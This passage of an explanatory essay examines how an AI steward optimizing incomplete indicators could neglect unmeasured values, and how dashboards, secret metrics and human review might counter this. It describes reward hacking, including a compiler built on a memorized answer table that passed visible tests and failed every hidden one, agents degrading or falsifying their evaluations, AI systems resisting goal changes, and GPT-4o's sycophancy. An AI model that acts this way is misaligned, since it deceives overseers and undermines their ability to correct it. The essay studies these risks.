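Even if coverage does fall, the harm doesn't have to keep growing. Wang and Huang base their claim that hacking becomes more severe "without bound" on Proposition 1, but that proposition doesn't establish that less coverage means more harm, and the table above is a counterexample. True value is lowest when people measure about a third of the things they care about, and it recovers as coverage falls further. If people measure nothing, all the agent's weights are half the true ones, so their proportions are right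 and it divides its effort ideally.

The claim would hold up better if the total reward weight stayed the same when fewer things were measured. Suppose the weights always add up to 100, and people measure only one of the 100 things. Each unmeasured thing then gets about 1% of its ideal effort, and true value drops to about a fifth of the best possible. A fixed total may be realistic, since reviewers with only one figure to look at are likely to care about it a lot. But the axioms don't include this assumption.

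Wang and Huang also consider an evaluator that judges everything and gives one score. They reply that one score is one dimension of feedback, so *K* is 1 however sophisticated the evaluator is. But a single score can depend on many qualities. If it equalled true value, an agent that maximized it would do exactly what people want. The outcome depends on which qualities affect the score and by how much.

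### What experiments suggest about the axioms

The closest test of the fifth axiom is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which had AI agents write 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked combinations of the same features, all of which the written specification required. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but results on the hidden ones varied widely. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. Zhao and colleagues think this is because connections between parts multiply faster than tests of single features, which is close to Wang and Huang's reasoning. However, the fit was loose (R² = 0.21), and more capable models had smaller gaps.

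Failing a hidden test doesn't always mean neglect, because the agent may be unable to make the features work together. In Wang and Huang's model, measuring a dimension always increases the effort it gets. When Zhao and colleagues added combination tests to the visible set, the gap between visible and hidden test scores shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

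One compiler run shows that λ can depend on more than the agent's motives. An automated search chose among versions of the program by their scores on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version, which looked up memorized answers in a 2,900-line table, passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones, so the search chose it. Even an agent that partly cares about doing the job properly can therefore act as if λ were 1 when it is part of a larger process.

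Some evidence also suggests that λ changes with training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models and reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming, meaning undesired actions that score well, by between 32% and 170%. Giving models more room to reason raised the rate slightly, with mixed results across environments. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison within one model family in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive and warns against pooling such exploits with under-investment in unmeasured qualities, which is a different mechanism. These rates are therefore only indirect evidence about λ, but they make it risky to assume that an agent's λ will stay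 at its last estimate.

The fourth axiom, a finite budget, is hard to deny, but growth can offset the shortfall. It did so when the recommender system's budget rose from 100 to 400, although the unmeasured attributes stayed at zero. In the square-root example, four times as much effort gives even the unmeasured thing slightly more than its ideal share of the old budget, though Wang and Huang would still count that as distortion. They also accept that effort on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one, which they think reduces the shortfall without removing it. People who favour broad dashboards rely heavily on this spillover.

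### From gaming the measures to degrading them

So far the agent has not tried to change the evaluation, a situation Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. They assume that coverage never improves as the agent gets more capable, because longer and more complicated work is harder to check even if nobody intends it to be. In the Campbell regime, the agent can also degrade the evaluation on purpose, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess, and must decide how to split its budget between this and real work.

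Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent starts manipulating its evaluation once its resources pass a threshold. Below the threshold, it gains more from real work. As its resources grow, further work brings diminishing returns, until it gains more from manipulation. Just past the threshold, a more capable agent might make people worse off, which they call a capability trap. Adding indicators might not help at that stage, because the agent could weaken the evaluation faster than people could extend it.

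They acknowledge that they haven't proved this. A full proof would need to show that the net benefit of manipulation changes with capability in the right way, which they haven't verified in general.

The conjecture also requires the agent to have a reason to damage the evaluation, which Wang and Huang's main model doesn't provide. In that model, the agent gives more weight to a quality when it is measured, and its reward depends on the real level of that quality. Losing an indicator would only lower the total it is trying to maximize. The agent would have such a reason if scores could rise without any real improvement, for example if clinics could record a death as a move abroad. Wang and Huang call such a gain a "gaming payoff" but don't specify how it arises. If it comes from false records, the threshold depends on how easily the agent can falsify them as well as on how capable it is, so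 a steward that runs the records office could reach it early.

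## The case for a broad dashboard

People who favour a broad dashboard compare it with what governments steer by now, which is often a single number, gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces. GDP began as a measure of economic activity and slowly became a proxy for the well-being of whole societies, according to *Counting What Counts* (2026) by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. Supporters argue that if one indicator measures well-being badly, thirty well-chosen ones should measure it better, though they rarely claim that a dashboard could capture everything that matters.

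### Beyond GDP

The complaint goes back at least to Simon Kuznets, who helped create national income accounting and warned against inferring a nation's welfare from its income. In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi argued that official statistics should shift emphasis from production to people's well-being, and should show whether that well-being can last.

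The expert group objects to what GDP leaves out, but it doesn't want to abolish the measure. It credits growth with paying for hospitals and schools, and indirectly with longer lives and fewer infant deaths. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also objected to GDP's omissions in remarks the Daily Tribune published as *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life* (2026). He pointed out that deforestation, overfishing and burning fossil fuels all count towards GDP, and that the figure is the same whether income goes to billionaires or to the poor. He asked for metrics that match people's goals instead of proxy measures. An incomplete dashboard is still a proxy, though it may be a better one than GDP.

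The expert group proposes 31 indicators, nearly half of them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Some cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet. Others cover present well-being, including health, work, security, social cohesion, the quality of institutions and how people feel about their own lives. The rest cover inequality and what future well-being depends on, such as forests, skills and working institutions.

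An AI steward's twenty years in charge would be easier to judge with this dashboard than with the original four indicators. If town councils had declined, the figures for social cohesion and institutions would have a fair chance of showing it. The dashboard has no domain for small languages, though the group lets countries add dimensions. The group also says it is myopic to judge AI only by its contribution to GDP.

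The dashboard is still a proposal. UN members agreed in 2024 to develop measures beyond GDP, and the group presented its report on 7 May 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), Mexico had mapped 21 of the 31 indicators by July, while Britain was tracking 59 well-being indicators of its own. A paper circulated to governments in September, after more than 160 submissions, found that some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and some wanted a single index. On 10 November the UN announced that the process was resuming and that negotiations on a General Assembly resolution would follow.

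The disagreement about a headline number matters here because nobody can maximize 31 figures without first deciding how much each is worth relative to the others. A single index already includes that decision, so it can serve directly as a target. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using many metrics and advise against combining them into one score. Keeping the metrics separate makes them harder to optimize mechanically, but it doesn't remove the weights, because whoever divides the budget between clinics and councils is weighing one against the other, perhaps without noticing.

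### Fewer omissions

An indicator gives some protection to whatever it measures. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, imagines a school whose measured outcomes are half reading and half arithmetic. Science, art and physical education then count for nothing, so the school has a reason to cut back on them. If inspectors also record the time spent in art classes, the school has a reason to keep at least some art.

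Hours are a crude measure of art teaching, since a bored class counts as much as an inspired one. Manheim thinks that even a rudimentary or biased measure can reduce the distortion, because an unmeasured subject has a weight of zero. On this view, people should add crude measures of friendship or local democracy to a steward's dashboard without waiting for good ones.

The earlier examples partly support him. In the recommender system, each added indicator helped. But with an agent that had some goodwill, adding indicators did harm until they covered about a third of the things that mattered. So if a steward has decent motives, a dashboard of thirty indicators could do more harm than having no dashboard, while one of ninety could do very little harm.

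Collecting more indicators also takes time and effort. Manheim notes that testing pupils in more subjects takes up class time and can encourage more teaching to the test. This burden may be smaller for an AI steward, which could presumably collect most statistics with little effort, but it would then be collecting the evidence about itself.

### Checks between indicators

A second indicator can also reveal that the first has become misleading. Manheim describes a company that rewards its staff for sales. If they start to pressure customers, sales rise at first, but repeat sales and customer satisfaction fall. A manager who watches all three figures can spot the problem before lost customers reduce total sales.

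Thomas and Uminsky describe a case in which England's health service had set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed that staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen that quickly. Either source alone could have been misleading, including the survey, since people misremember how long they waited. Officials could still see from the 21-point gap that something needed investigating.

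The same method would help against a steward whose clinics record deaths as moves abroad, because other countries would have no record of matching arrivals. It can also help when the figures are honest. If income and health keep rising while trust falls, people may suspect that something else is being sacrificed for those gains.

These checks work only if the indicators don't share a fault. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study that used medical records to find what predicts a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors, though none of them makes sense as a cause. The records showed only who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been given the billing code for a stroke, so the model was mostly finding people who use a lot of health care. Ten more indicators from the same billing records would have agreed with each other and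 been wrong in the same way.

Indicators are likely to share faults under an AI steward, because it would run the clinics, the registry and probably the survey office. People would therefore need to gather some of the figures themselves. The expert group wants universities and civil society to monitor progress independently, partly with data that citizens collect. Even a few hundred volunteers counting the people in their own streets could check a population register, as long as the steward doesn't choose the streets.

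Thomas and Uminsky would also combine the metrics with qualitative accounts in people's own words. They cite the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argued that because nobody can foresee everything users will experience, nobody can know in advance which metrics would capture it. A complaint that the town council no longer meets can reach a reviewer even if no indicator covers councils. Thomas and Uminsky also want the people a system affects most to help choose its metrics, since they are likely to know what an outsider's list would miss.

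### Faking many figures at once

Thomas and Uminsky quote advice on metrics from the *Harvard Business Review* that "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once". The article's example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours and instead used seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and contribution to the community.

Hennessy and Goodhart's model of manipulation shows why this could work. With a weight of 2 on one indicator and a cost parameter of 4, manipulation inflated the prediction by 1. Suppose the statistician instead spreads that weight equally over four indicators, each as hard to fake as the first. People then shift each indicator by 0.125, which adds 0.0625 to the prediction. The total inflation is 0.25, a quarter of the original. With forty such indicators, it would be a fortieth of the original.

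That calculation assumes that manipulating each indicator takes separate effort. Manheim warns against adding metrics that can all be exploited in the same way. Adding tests in history and biology, for example, does not protect against pupils who cheat on tests. Similarly, once a steward with access to the national statistics database had changed the first figure, changing the fortieth might take almost no extra effort.

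False figures also have to be consistent with one another. Four indicators form 6 pairs and forty form 780, and an implausible relation in any pair could reveal the fraud. A human official would struggle to keep so many relations plausible, but a steward that can model a whole economy probably would not.

At Clifford Chance, too, the kind of criteria may have mattered more than the number. Billable hours are counted, but somebody has to judge integrity and the quality of work. Manheim lists human judgment and peer ratings, which he calls soft metrics, as a defence in their own right. A programmer who writes fast, sloppy code can finish more lines but is unlikely to impress the colleagues who have to maintain the code. People can manipulate judgment too, by flattering the judges or looking busy, so it adds most to a dashboard whose other indicators have different weaknesses.

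### Indicators the steward cannot predict

People could also hide which indicators count. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations. If candidates don't know which part of the subject the examiners will ask about, they have to learn all of it.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes what can happen when an evaluator doesn't keep its weights secret. *U.S. News* published the exact weights in its ranking of American law schools, including 25% for selectivity and 20% for placing graduates in jobs. Some schools cut their full-time places, which raised their median admission-test score, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would stop fully disclosing its method.

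Ederer and colleagues modelled when it helps to keep a pay formula secret. An agent works on two tasks, and the principal wants a reasonable balance between them. Only the agent knows which task it finds easier. If the principal publishes a linear pay formula, at least one type of agent will neglect a task completely, and offering a choice of formulas doesn't solve this. The principal instead writes two formulas, one favouring each task, and commits to choosing between them at random. The agent must divide its effort before learning which formula applies.

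Suppose, using invented numbers, that one formula pays 3 for each hour spent on health and 1 for each hour spent on schooling, and another reverses these rates. The two formulas are equally likely, and an agent must divide ten hours between the tasks before learning which applies. If it spends them all on health, it receives either 30 or 10. If it spends five hours on each, it receives 20 under either formula. The average is 20 both ways, so an agent that dislikes risk prefers to split its time.

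Ederer and colleagues find that this beats every published formula in some settings, for instance when the agent only slightly prefers one task. It does worse than at least one published formula if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the agent doesn't mind risk much, or if the principal doesn't care enough about balance. The agent also dislikes uncertain pay, so the principal has to offer more money.

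The condition about risk is a problem for an AI steward. A system that maximizes its expected score is indifferent between a certain score of 20 and an even chance of 30 or 10. If it finds health slightly easier, it will put all ten hours into health, just as it would under a single formula that gave both tasks a weight of 2. Randomizing between known indicators would therefore not restrain it unless its designers had made it risk-averse.

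A lottery could still widen the list of things that count. Suppose people can think of 100 indicators but can measure only ten a year. After the year ends, they draw ten by lot and give each ten times the usual weight. Each indicator then has the same expected weight as if all 100 had been measured, so even a risk-neutral steward has a reason to look after every one. This would ease Wang and Huang's worry that evaluation can't keep up with the number of things to check. But reviewers would have to be able to measure any indicator drawn, so the lottery couldn't include a value that nobody knows how to measure.

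Drawing lots at the end also avoids a weakness of ordinary secrets. Manheim expects secret metrics to leak over time, because people see who receives rewards and work out why. He therefore recommends changing a secret metric after one use, as schools write a new exam each year. A steward would probably infer a fixed secret list much faster than an employee could, but it can't infer the result of a draw that hasn't happened.

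Letting people choose the metric afterwards at their discretion is riskier, because they can pick whichever one supports the decision they wanted to make. Manheim suggests allowing them only to drop or reweight parts of a formula everyone has seen, or leaving the choice to an uninvolved third party. He accepts that people may still find this unfair, and that feedback comes too late to teach them much. Fairness to the steward may not matter, but the public would want to know how the steward was being judged, and it would know anything the public knew.

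### Measures that never become targets

People can also use a dashboard only as evidence. Manheim calls an indicator a measure when people use it this way and a metric when they use it to reward or punish. A company could use its performance figures as metrics, to decide who gets a bonus, or as measures, to find out who is doing well and ask them to help colleagues who are falling behind. Manheim compares a measure to a noise from a car engine, which rarely identifies the fault but prompts the driver to look.

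Much of the beyond-GDP programme began as an attempt to show people a fuller picture. But the expert group also wants governments to build the dashboard into planning, budgeting and accountability, and international bodies to use it in finance decisions and in classifying countries. Once money depends on the figures, governments have a reason to improve them even if the conditions they measure stay the same.

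Manheim gives an example of how easily this happens. British schools used a phonics check for six-year-olds that researchers had validated for finding children at risk of reading problems. It soon became a way to grade teachers and schools, without any redesign, because the scores already existed and somebody wanted to hold schools to account.

Using indicators only to trigger investigations, never rewards, would relieve some of the pressure to game them. Some pressure would remain, because a steward that dislikes investigations would rather not trigger one. But the investigators would look at the councils directly, so the steward could satisfy them only by deceiving them too or by having kept the councils going.

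### When a weighted sum is enough

It may be better to judge a dashboard by whether some weighted sum of its indicators rises and falls with true value than by how many indicators it has. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, each attribute is either in the proxy or missing from it, but real indicators often respond to many things at once. When people rate their life satisfaction, the answer may depend on their health, income, friends and safety, and perhaps on whether they can use their grandmother's language at the market. One survey question could therefore respond to values that nobody had thought to list.

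The economists Feltham and Xie (1994) studied this in *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations*. The economist Budde treats their article as the start of the literature on congruity, which is how closely a measure reflects the agent's contribution to the principal's goal.

A small example in the style of their model leaves out measurement noise and risk. Three values count equally, and each unit of effort on any of them adds 1 to true value. The cost of effort is half the sum of the squares of the amounts put into the three values, and the surplus is the value produced minus this cost. The surplus is largest when the agent puts one unit into each value, which produces 3, costs 1.5 and leaves a surplus of 1.5.

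Suppose people can reward the agent only through indicators. Indicator A is the sum of the first and third values, and indicator B is the sum of the second and third. The agent raises its effort on each value until the burden of the next unit equals the reward for it, so its effort on that value equals the total weight of the indicators that respond to it.

| Indicators and weights | Effort on the three values | Value produced | Cost of effort | Surplus |
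|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weight 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A and B, weight 1 each | 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| A and B, weight 2/3 each | 0.67, 0.67, 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Ideal | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With only A, the best weight is 1 and the second value gets nothing. If people add B at the same weight, the surplus doesn't improve, because the agent is now rewarded twice for the third value and overdoes it. To raise the surplus to 1.33, they have to lower both weights to two thirds. So the benefit of a new indicator can depend on changing the weights of the old ones.

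Two indicators can't reach a surplus of 1.5 because no weighted sum of A and B treats all three values equally. Whatever the weights, the third value counts for as much as the first and second together. But if the third value is worth twice as much as each of the others, a weight of 1 on each indicator gives the best possible surplus, even though people have three values and only two indicators. The agent's effort is then 1, 1 and 2, which produces 6 and costs 3, leaving a surplus of 3.

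In the original case, a single indicator that responded equally to all three values would do even better than A and B together. With a weight of 1, it would give the ideal surplus of 1.5. An indicator that misses some values can also do well. If people have ten equally important values and an indicator responds equally to eight of them, the best achievable surplus is 4 out of a possible 5. A list much shorter than the list of human values can therefore steer an agent well if its indicators respond to the right things in the right proportions, which is probably the most serious answer to the claim that any incomplete list fails.

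Getting the proportions right can require weights that look absurd. Suppose people add a third indicator, C, that responds only to the third value. They can now reach the full 1.5, but only with a weight of 1 on A, 1 on B and −1 on C. If C measured health, the steward would lose points on C whenever health improved. The total would still be correct, because A and B each reward health already, but a government seems very unlikely to publish such a formula.

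People would also have to know the right proportions to set the weights, so Neth's complaint about updating proxies applies here too. Life satisfaction avoids part of this difficulty because each respondent does the weighing. But it leaves out anyone who can't answer the survey, such as people not yet born, which is one reason the expert group has separate indicators for forests and other capital.

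### Values outside the sum and changing conditions

Suppose there is a fourth value, as important as the other three, and no indicator responds to it. The best possible surplus is now 2, but an agent with perfect incentives on the first three values still puts no effort into the fourth and produces only 1.5. Adding a hundred more indicators that respond only to the first three would not change this.

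The example is mild in one respect: effort on one value doesn't make effort on another harder, so the fourth value is left alone. If it competed with the others for land and labour, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot would reduce it to its minimum. A broad indicator like life satisfaction makes gaps in measurement rarer but doesn't rule them out. After a language has died, children who grow up happily in another one may rate their lives as highly as their grandparents did, and the survey will show no loss.

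The weights can also go out of date. They were right in the case where the third value counted double, but further gains in a value usually matter less as people get more of it. The usual defence of a weighted sum is that true value changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the world. That defence doesn't cover the large changes an AI steward would make with twenty years and most of an economy.

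Suppose the agent keeps producing 1, 1 and 2 units of the three values, at a cost of 3, while the third value becomes less important. When a unit of the third value is worth 2, the surplus is 3. When it is worth 1, the surplus is 1, and when it is worth nothing, the output is worth only 2 and the surplus is −1. Reweighting the same two indicators would raise the last two surpluses to 1.33 and 0.33. But A and B both stay at 3 throughout, so someone watching only the dashboard would have no reason to change the weights.

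## The case for human review and revised goals

A person might have learned when to change the weights on indicators A and B by talking to the people affected, but never by watching the indicators alone. Supporters of human review therefore think it is acceptable for a list of goals to be incomplete, as long as people keep examining the results and correcting the list. People already deal with one another this way, since hardly any agreement covers everything the parties care about.

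### What contracts leave out

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's objective to a contract. Economists call a contract complete if it states what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's goals, but people can rarely write one. They can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything a contract might mention. Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. Suppose a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Presumably the farmer doesn't owe the peas if a hurricane destroys the crop and the buyer doesn't owe the money if the peas are rotten, but the contract mentions neither case.

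Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in AI objectives for much the same reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the designers didn't anticipate that it would circle the targets that earned points and never finish the race.

Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps in it deliberately. If they expect to know more later, they may do better to renegotiate then or let a court fill the gap. Designers can likewise plan to revise an objective once they see what the system does with it. People could put an AI steward in charge with four indicators they know to be inadequate, and add others as problems appear. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the designers then have to weigh the risk of releasing a misaligned system now against what they would learn by waiting.

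Their main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. One day there is a vase in its path. The robot gets a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking vases, so it ignores the vase. A person paid only for moving boxes would walk around it, because human contracts also have implied terms. If she broke the vase, a court might make her pay for it, her employer might fire her, other people might stop hiring her, and she would probably feel guilty. Both sides know this when they agree on the job, so they can safely leave vases out of the contract.

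A steward that could read implied terms would need a much shorter list of indicators, because it would protect small languages and town councils without being told to, as the mover protects the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't propose writing a community's norms into the machine. They consider that as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends too much on the circumstances. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods.

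They want an AI system to predict whether a community would condemn an action in a given situation and to count that condemnation against the action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in the condensed version of the same paper, compare this to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the imagined observer through whose eyes people judge their own conduct. Fines and lost friendships seem hard to apply to a machine, but designers might be able to give it an equivalent of guilt by assigning a loss to any action it predicts people would judge wrongful.

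This is a conjecture about what a solution needs. Norms may also protect a vase better than a language. Breaking a vase is a single visible act that most people would condemn. If a steward moves 1% of the money for language teaching to clinics each year, the teaching eventually disappears without any step that the community would clearly call wrong. Predicted disapproval is also a proxy, and a steward could keep it low by making cuts where nobody would notice.

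### Review at regular intervals

Checking an AI system's values only before handing over control can miss a catastrophic disagreement. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, model researchers who test whether a system's values are close enough to human ones, then release it to optimize without limit. In their example, the system controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. The system agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1. A test that tolerates disagreement about a quarter of the settings would pass this system, which would then crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, any test that tolerates disagreement about even one state can pass a catastrophic system.

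Reviewing results after the handover wouldn't prevent the first collision either, so it mainly protects against harm that builds up gradually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of the human and the robot to include such reviews. At regular intervals, the human sees everything that has happened so far and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. The human can now always stop before the damage gets large, so the earlier theorem no longer guarantees a loss. They then ask how much good the robot can do before the human has to stop it.

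Proposition 3 states that if people assume the worst about the robot, the best result they can guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. The model requires only that the robot raise its score, so it could destroy a huge amount of an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one. In the recommender system example, the robot could wipe out nearly all content diversity to earn one more cent of revenue. It could do this in any interval, however short, so frequent reviews wouldn't help.

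Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient. An efficient robot never chooses a state if another possible state would score at least as well while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. It still takes resources from unmeasured attributes, but only to improve measured ones. The earlier table for the recommender system relied on a similar assumption, since the robot used up the spare budget before reducing diversity or well-being.

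A capable steward has some reason to be efficient, because resources it destroys can't raise its score. But it has no reason to avoid damage that doesn't lower its score. If it can build a clinic equally well on either of two sites, and one holds the town hall, the efficient choice is the other site, but it would get the same score for either.

### Choosing what to target

With an efficient robot, people can choose a proxy that is safe for a while. Under Theorem 3, the proxy should target the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, meaning those where one more unit of the budget would add most to true value. It must weigh them as true value does when everything else stays at its present level. Any efficient change that raises the proxy then also raises true value, as long as the state remains close enough to where it started.

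At the recommender system's starting point, for example, a unit of budget adds twice as much true value when put into revenue as when put into well-being, so people gain when the robot moves a small amount from well-being to revenue. The guarantee is only local because each move reduces the value that another unit would add in revenue and increases the value it would add in well-being.

Sensitivity depends on what people currently lack, which may differ from what they would call most important. Most people would rank breathable air above bus service, but in a town with clean air and no buses, the steward should work on the buses. If the air gets worse, the target should change.

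Proposition 4 turns this into a repeated process. At each review, people identify the attributes that are now most sensitive and give the robot a new proxy. Each step improves on the last if the robot can't leave the safe neighbourhood between reviews. If the guarantee holds for changes of up to 2 units and the robot can move the world by at most half a unit a year, people need to review it at least every four years. If it becomes ten times as fast, they need to do so every 4.8 months. A steward would probably speed up as it improved, so it would need more frequent reviews even though its human reviewers hadn't become faster. The neighbourhood also shrinks as the sensitivities approach one another, so people have to review more often as they get closer to the best state.

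### How late a review can come

Suppose the robot in the recommender system raises revenue and engagement quality each by half a unit a year, starting from a state worth 18. The table shows what people find if they first review it after a given number of years.

| First review after | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 | 5 | 20 |
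| 5 years | 5.5 | 4.44 | 19.9 |
| 6 years | 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
| 7 years | 6.5 | 2.78 | 18.6 |
| 8 years | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 9 years | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

After four years, all four attributes are equally sensitive, so no change can help and people should stop. If they review the system a year later, diversity and well-being are the most sensitive, so they target those instead. After another year, all four attributes are within 0.1 of 5 and true value is back at 20.0. Yearly reviews can therefore keep the system close to its best state, even though the proxy never includes more than two of the four attributes.

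Reviewing a year or two late loses little true value, because true value is nearly flat around its peak. But in the eighth year alone it falls by 2.6 units, more than the 2 that the robot gained in its first four years. If people first review after nine years and switch the target to diversity and well-being, true value climbs again and passes through 20. If they then wait until the robot has finished again, diversity and well-being end at 7.07, the other two at 0, and true value is back at 14.1.

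The example understates the risk of reviewing late, because every attribute in it can recover as soon as the robot puts resources back. When the last speaker of a language has died, changing the target later cannot bring the language back as a living one. For values like that, people would have to review well before the loss became serious.

The method can also stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at 3 and well-being is at 8.54. This state uses the whole budget and is worth 17.5. People can target only two of the three scarce attributes, so the robot might take resources from the third, where they are just as valuable, instead of from well-being. Theorem 3 therefore does not guarantee an improvement, although a state worth 20 is possible.

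Proposition 5 removes this obstacle by requiring the robot to hold everything outside the proxy constant. People target the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot can only trade one against the other. In the stalled example, they first target revenue and well-being, which both end at 6.40, and the total rises to 18.8. Next they target engagement quality and revenue, which both end at 5, and the total rises to 19.4. Finally they target diversity and well-being, and all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process always converges to the best possible state if true value is concave and the constraint is convex. Roughly, this means that further gains in an attribute never become more valuable or take fewer resources.

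This method depends mostly on holding the unmeasured attributes constant. While they stay constant, any change in the proxy is an equal change in true value, so it no longer matters if a review comes late. But nobody knows how to make a robot leave unchanged a long list of things that nobody has written down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this requirement and the efficiency assumption are both hard to put into practice.

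### Neth's objections to changing the proxy

These instructions are open to Neth's objection that people settle for a proxy because they can't measure every attribute or its sensitivity. To use Proposition 5, they would also need to check that the unmeasured attributes stay constant, which is difficult without measuring them.

He also objects that the result relies on compactness, which fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state can be worth less than 0, for example, then the set of states worth at least 0 includes every possible state, even those with some attribute at minus a million, so the set has no bound. But people might reasonably think there is a worst possible world, and proxies can fail in that case too.

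How serious the measurement objection is depends on why the proxy leaves values out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot receives an incomplete proxy because listing everything people care about is intractable. People might still be able to check any one of those things, even if they can't specify them all at once. A town could inspect its language classes one year and its river the next, and changing the proxy would then work much as intended. Neth has in mind values that people can't measure even when they try, such as how much a friendship is worth to the two friends, and changing the proxy does little for those.

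Reviewers may also not need exact sensitivities. In the recommender system, they need to know only that diversity and well-being are now scarcer than revenue, and users might tell them so. Such rough judgments are most useful when some values are clearly scarcer than others, and become less reliable as the differences shrink. In that example, though, mistakes near the point where all four are equal also do little harm. Reviewers are most likely to overlook people whose losses they haven't thought to ask about, such as speakers of a language none of them know.

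### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests stopping the AI system when life starts getting worse and then looking for a better proxy, which requires less of people. Researchers have proposed similar rules that stop a system automatically, but in Neth's version people decide when to stop.

This rule limits the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that people will reach the best state or even end up better off than they started, since things could get worse from the first day. In the table above, people who stopped as soon as true value began to fall would stop just after the fourth year, when it was still nearly 20, and they could do so without knowing any sensitivities.

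Neth sees several difficulties, one of which is that the effects of optimizing a proxy may take time to appear. Suppose people notice a decline only once true value has dropped by half a unit, which happens in the sixth year. If they feel the effects immediately, they stop that year, when true value is 19.5. If they feel them two years late, they stop in the eighth year, when it is 16, which is worse than where they began. If a steward damaged how children learn to get along with one another, the results might not show for twenty years.

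People also have to work out why things are getting worse. Neth mentions natural disasters and hostile agents, either of which could lower true value while the AI system is still helping, so people might switch off a steward that was doing well. It seems just as easy to leave a harmful steward running, because a good harvest or a new medicine could hide the damage. Keeping one province outside the steward's control would give people a comparison, but a steward that ran the rest of the country would still affect that province through prices and migration.

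Lastly, the AI system has to let people stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution also needs this, because their robot must not hinder attempts to change its proxy. Neth thinks ensuring this is arguably easier than finding the best proxy for every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare it to renegotiating a contract, where the principal often has to pay the agent to accept new terms, and the amount depends on the old contract. An AI system that can resist changes to its goals might require a similar buyout, so designers should think about how they will change an objective before they set the first one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also mention that a system uncertain about its objective may have an incentive to allow human input, because that input helps it identify the objective.

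OpenAI followed something like the stopping rule in April 2025. On a Friday, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company recognized the problem by Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Stopping was easier here because the earlier version was still available and the fault showed up in ordinary conversations. In the announcement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also acknowledged that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The stopping rule is weakest against harm that develops slowly.

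### What reviewers can know

OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked with the model felt that its behavior was slightly off. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. It had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the only warning from the review was the testers' impressions, which were vague and did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem.

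Users' ratings and testers' impressions were both human feedback, but they had different effects. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI believes this probably contributed to the flattery. Asking users again whether they liked the answers was therefore unlikely to expose the problem. The testers could notice something the other measures missed because they could ask about anything and form their own impressions of the answers. Human judgment seems to add most when the system hasn't been trained to win approval and reviewers can look beyond what the scores already measure.

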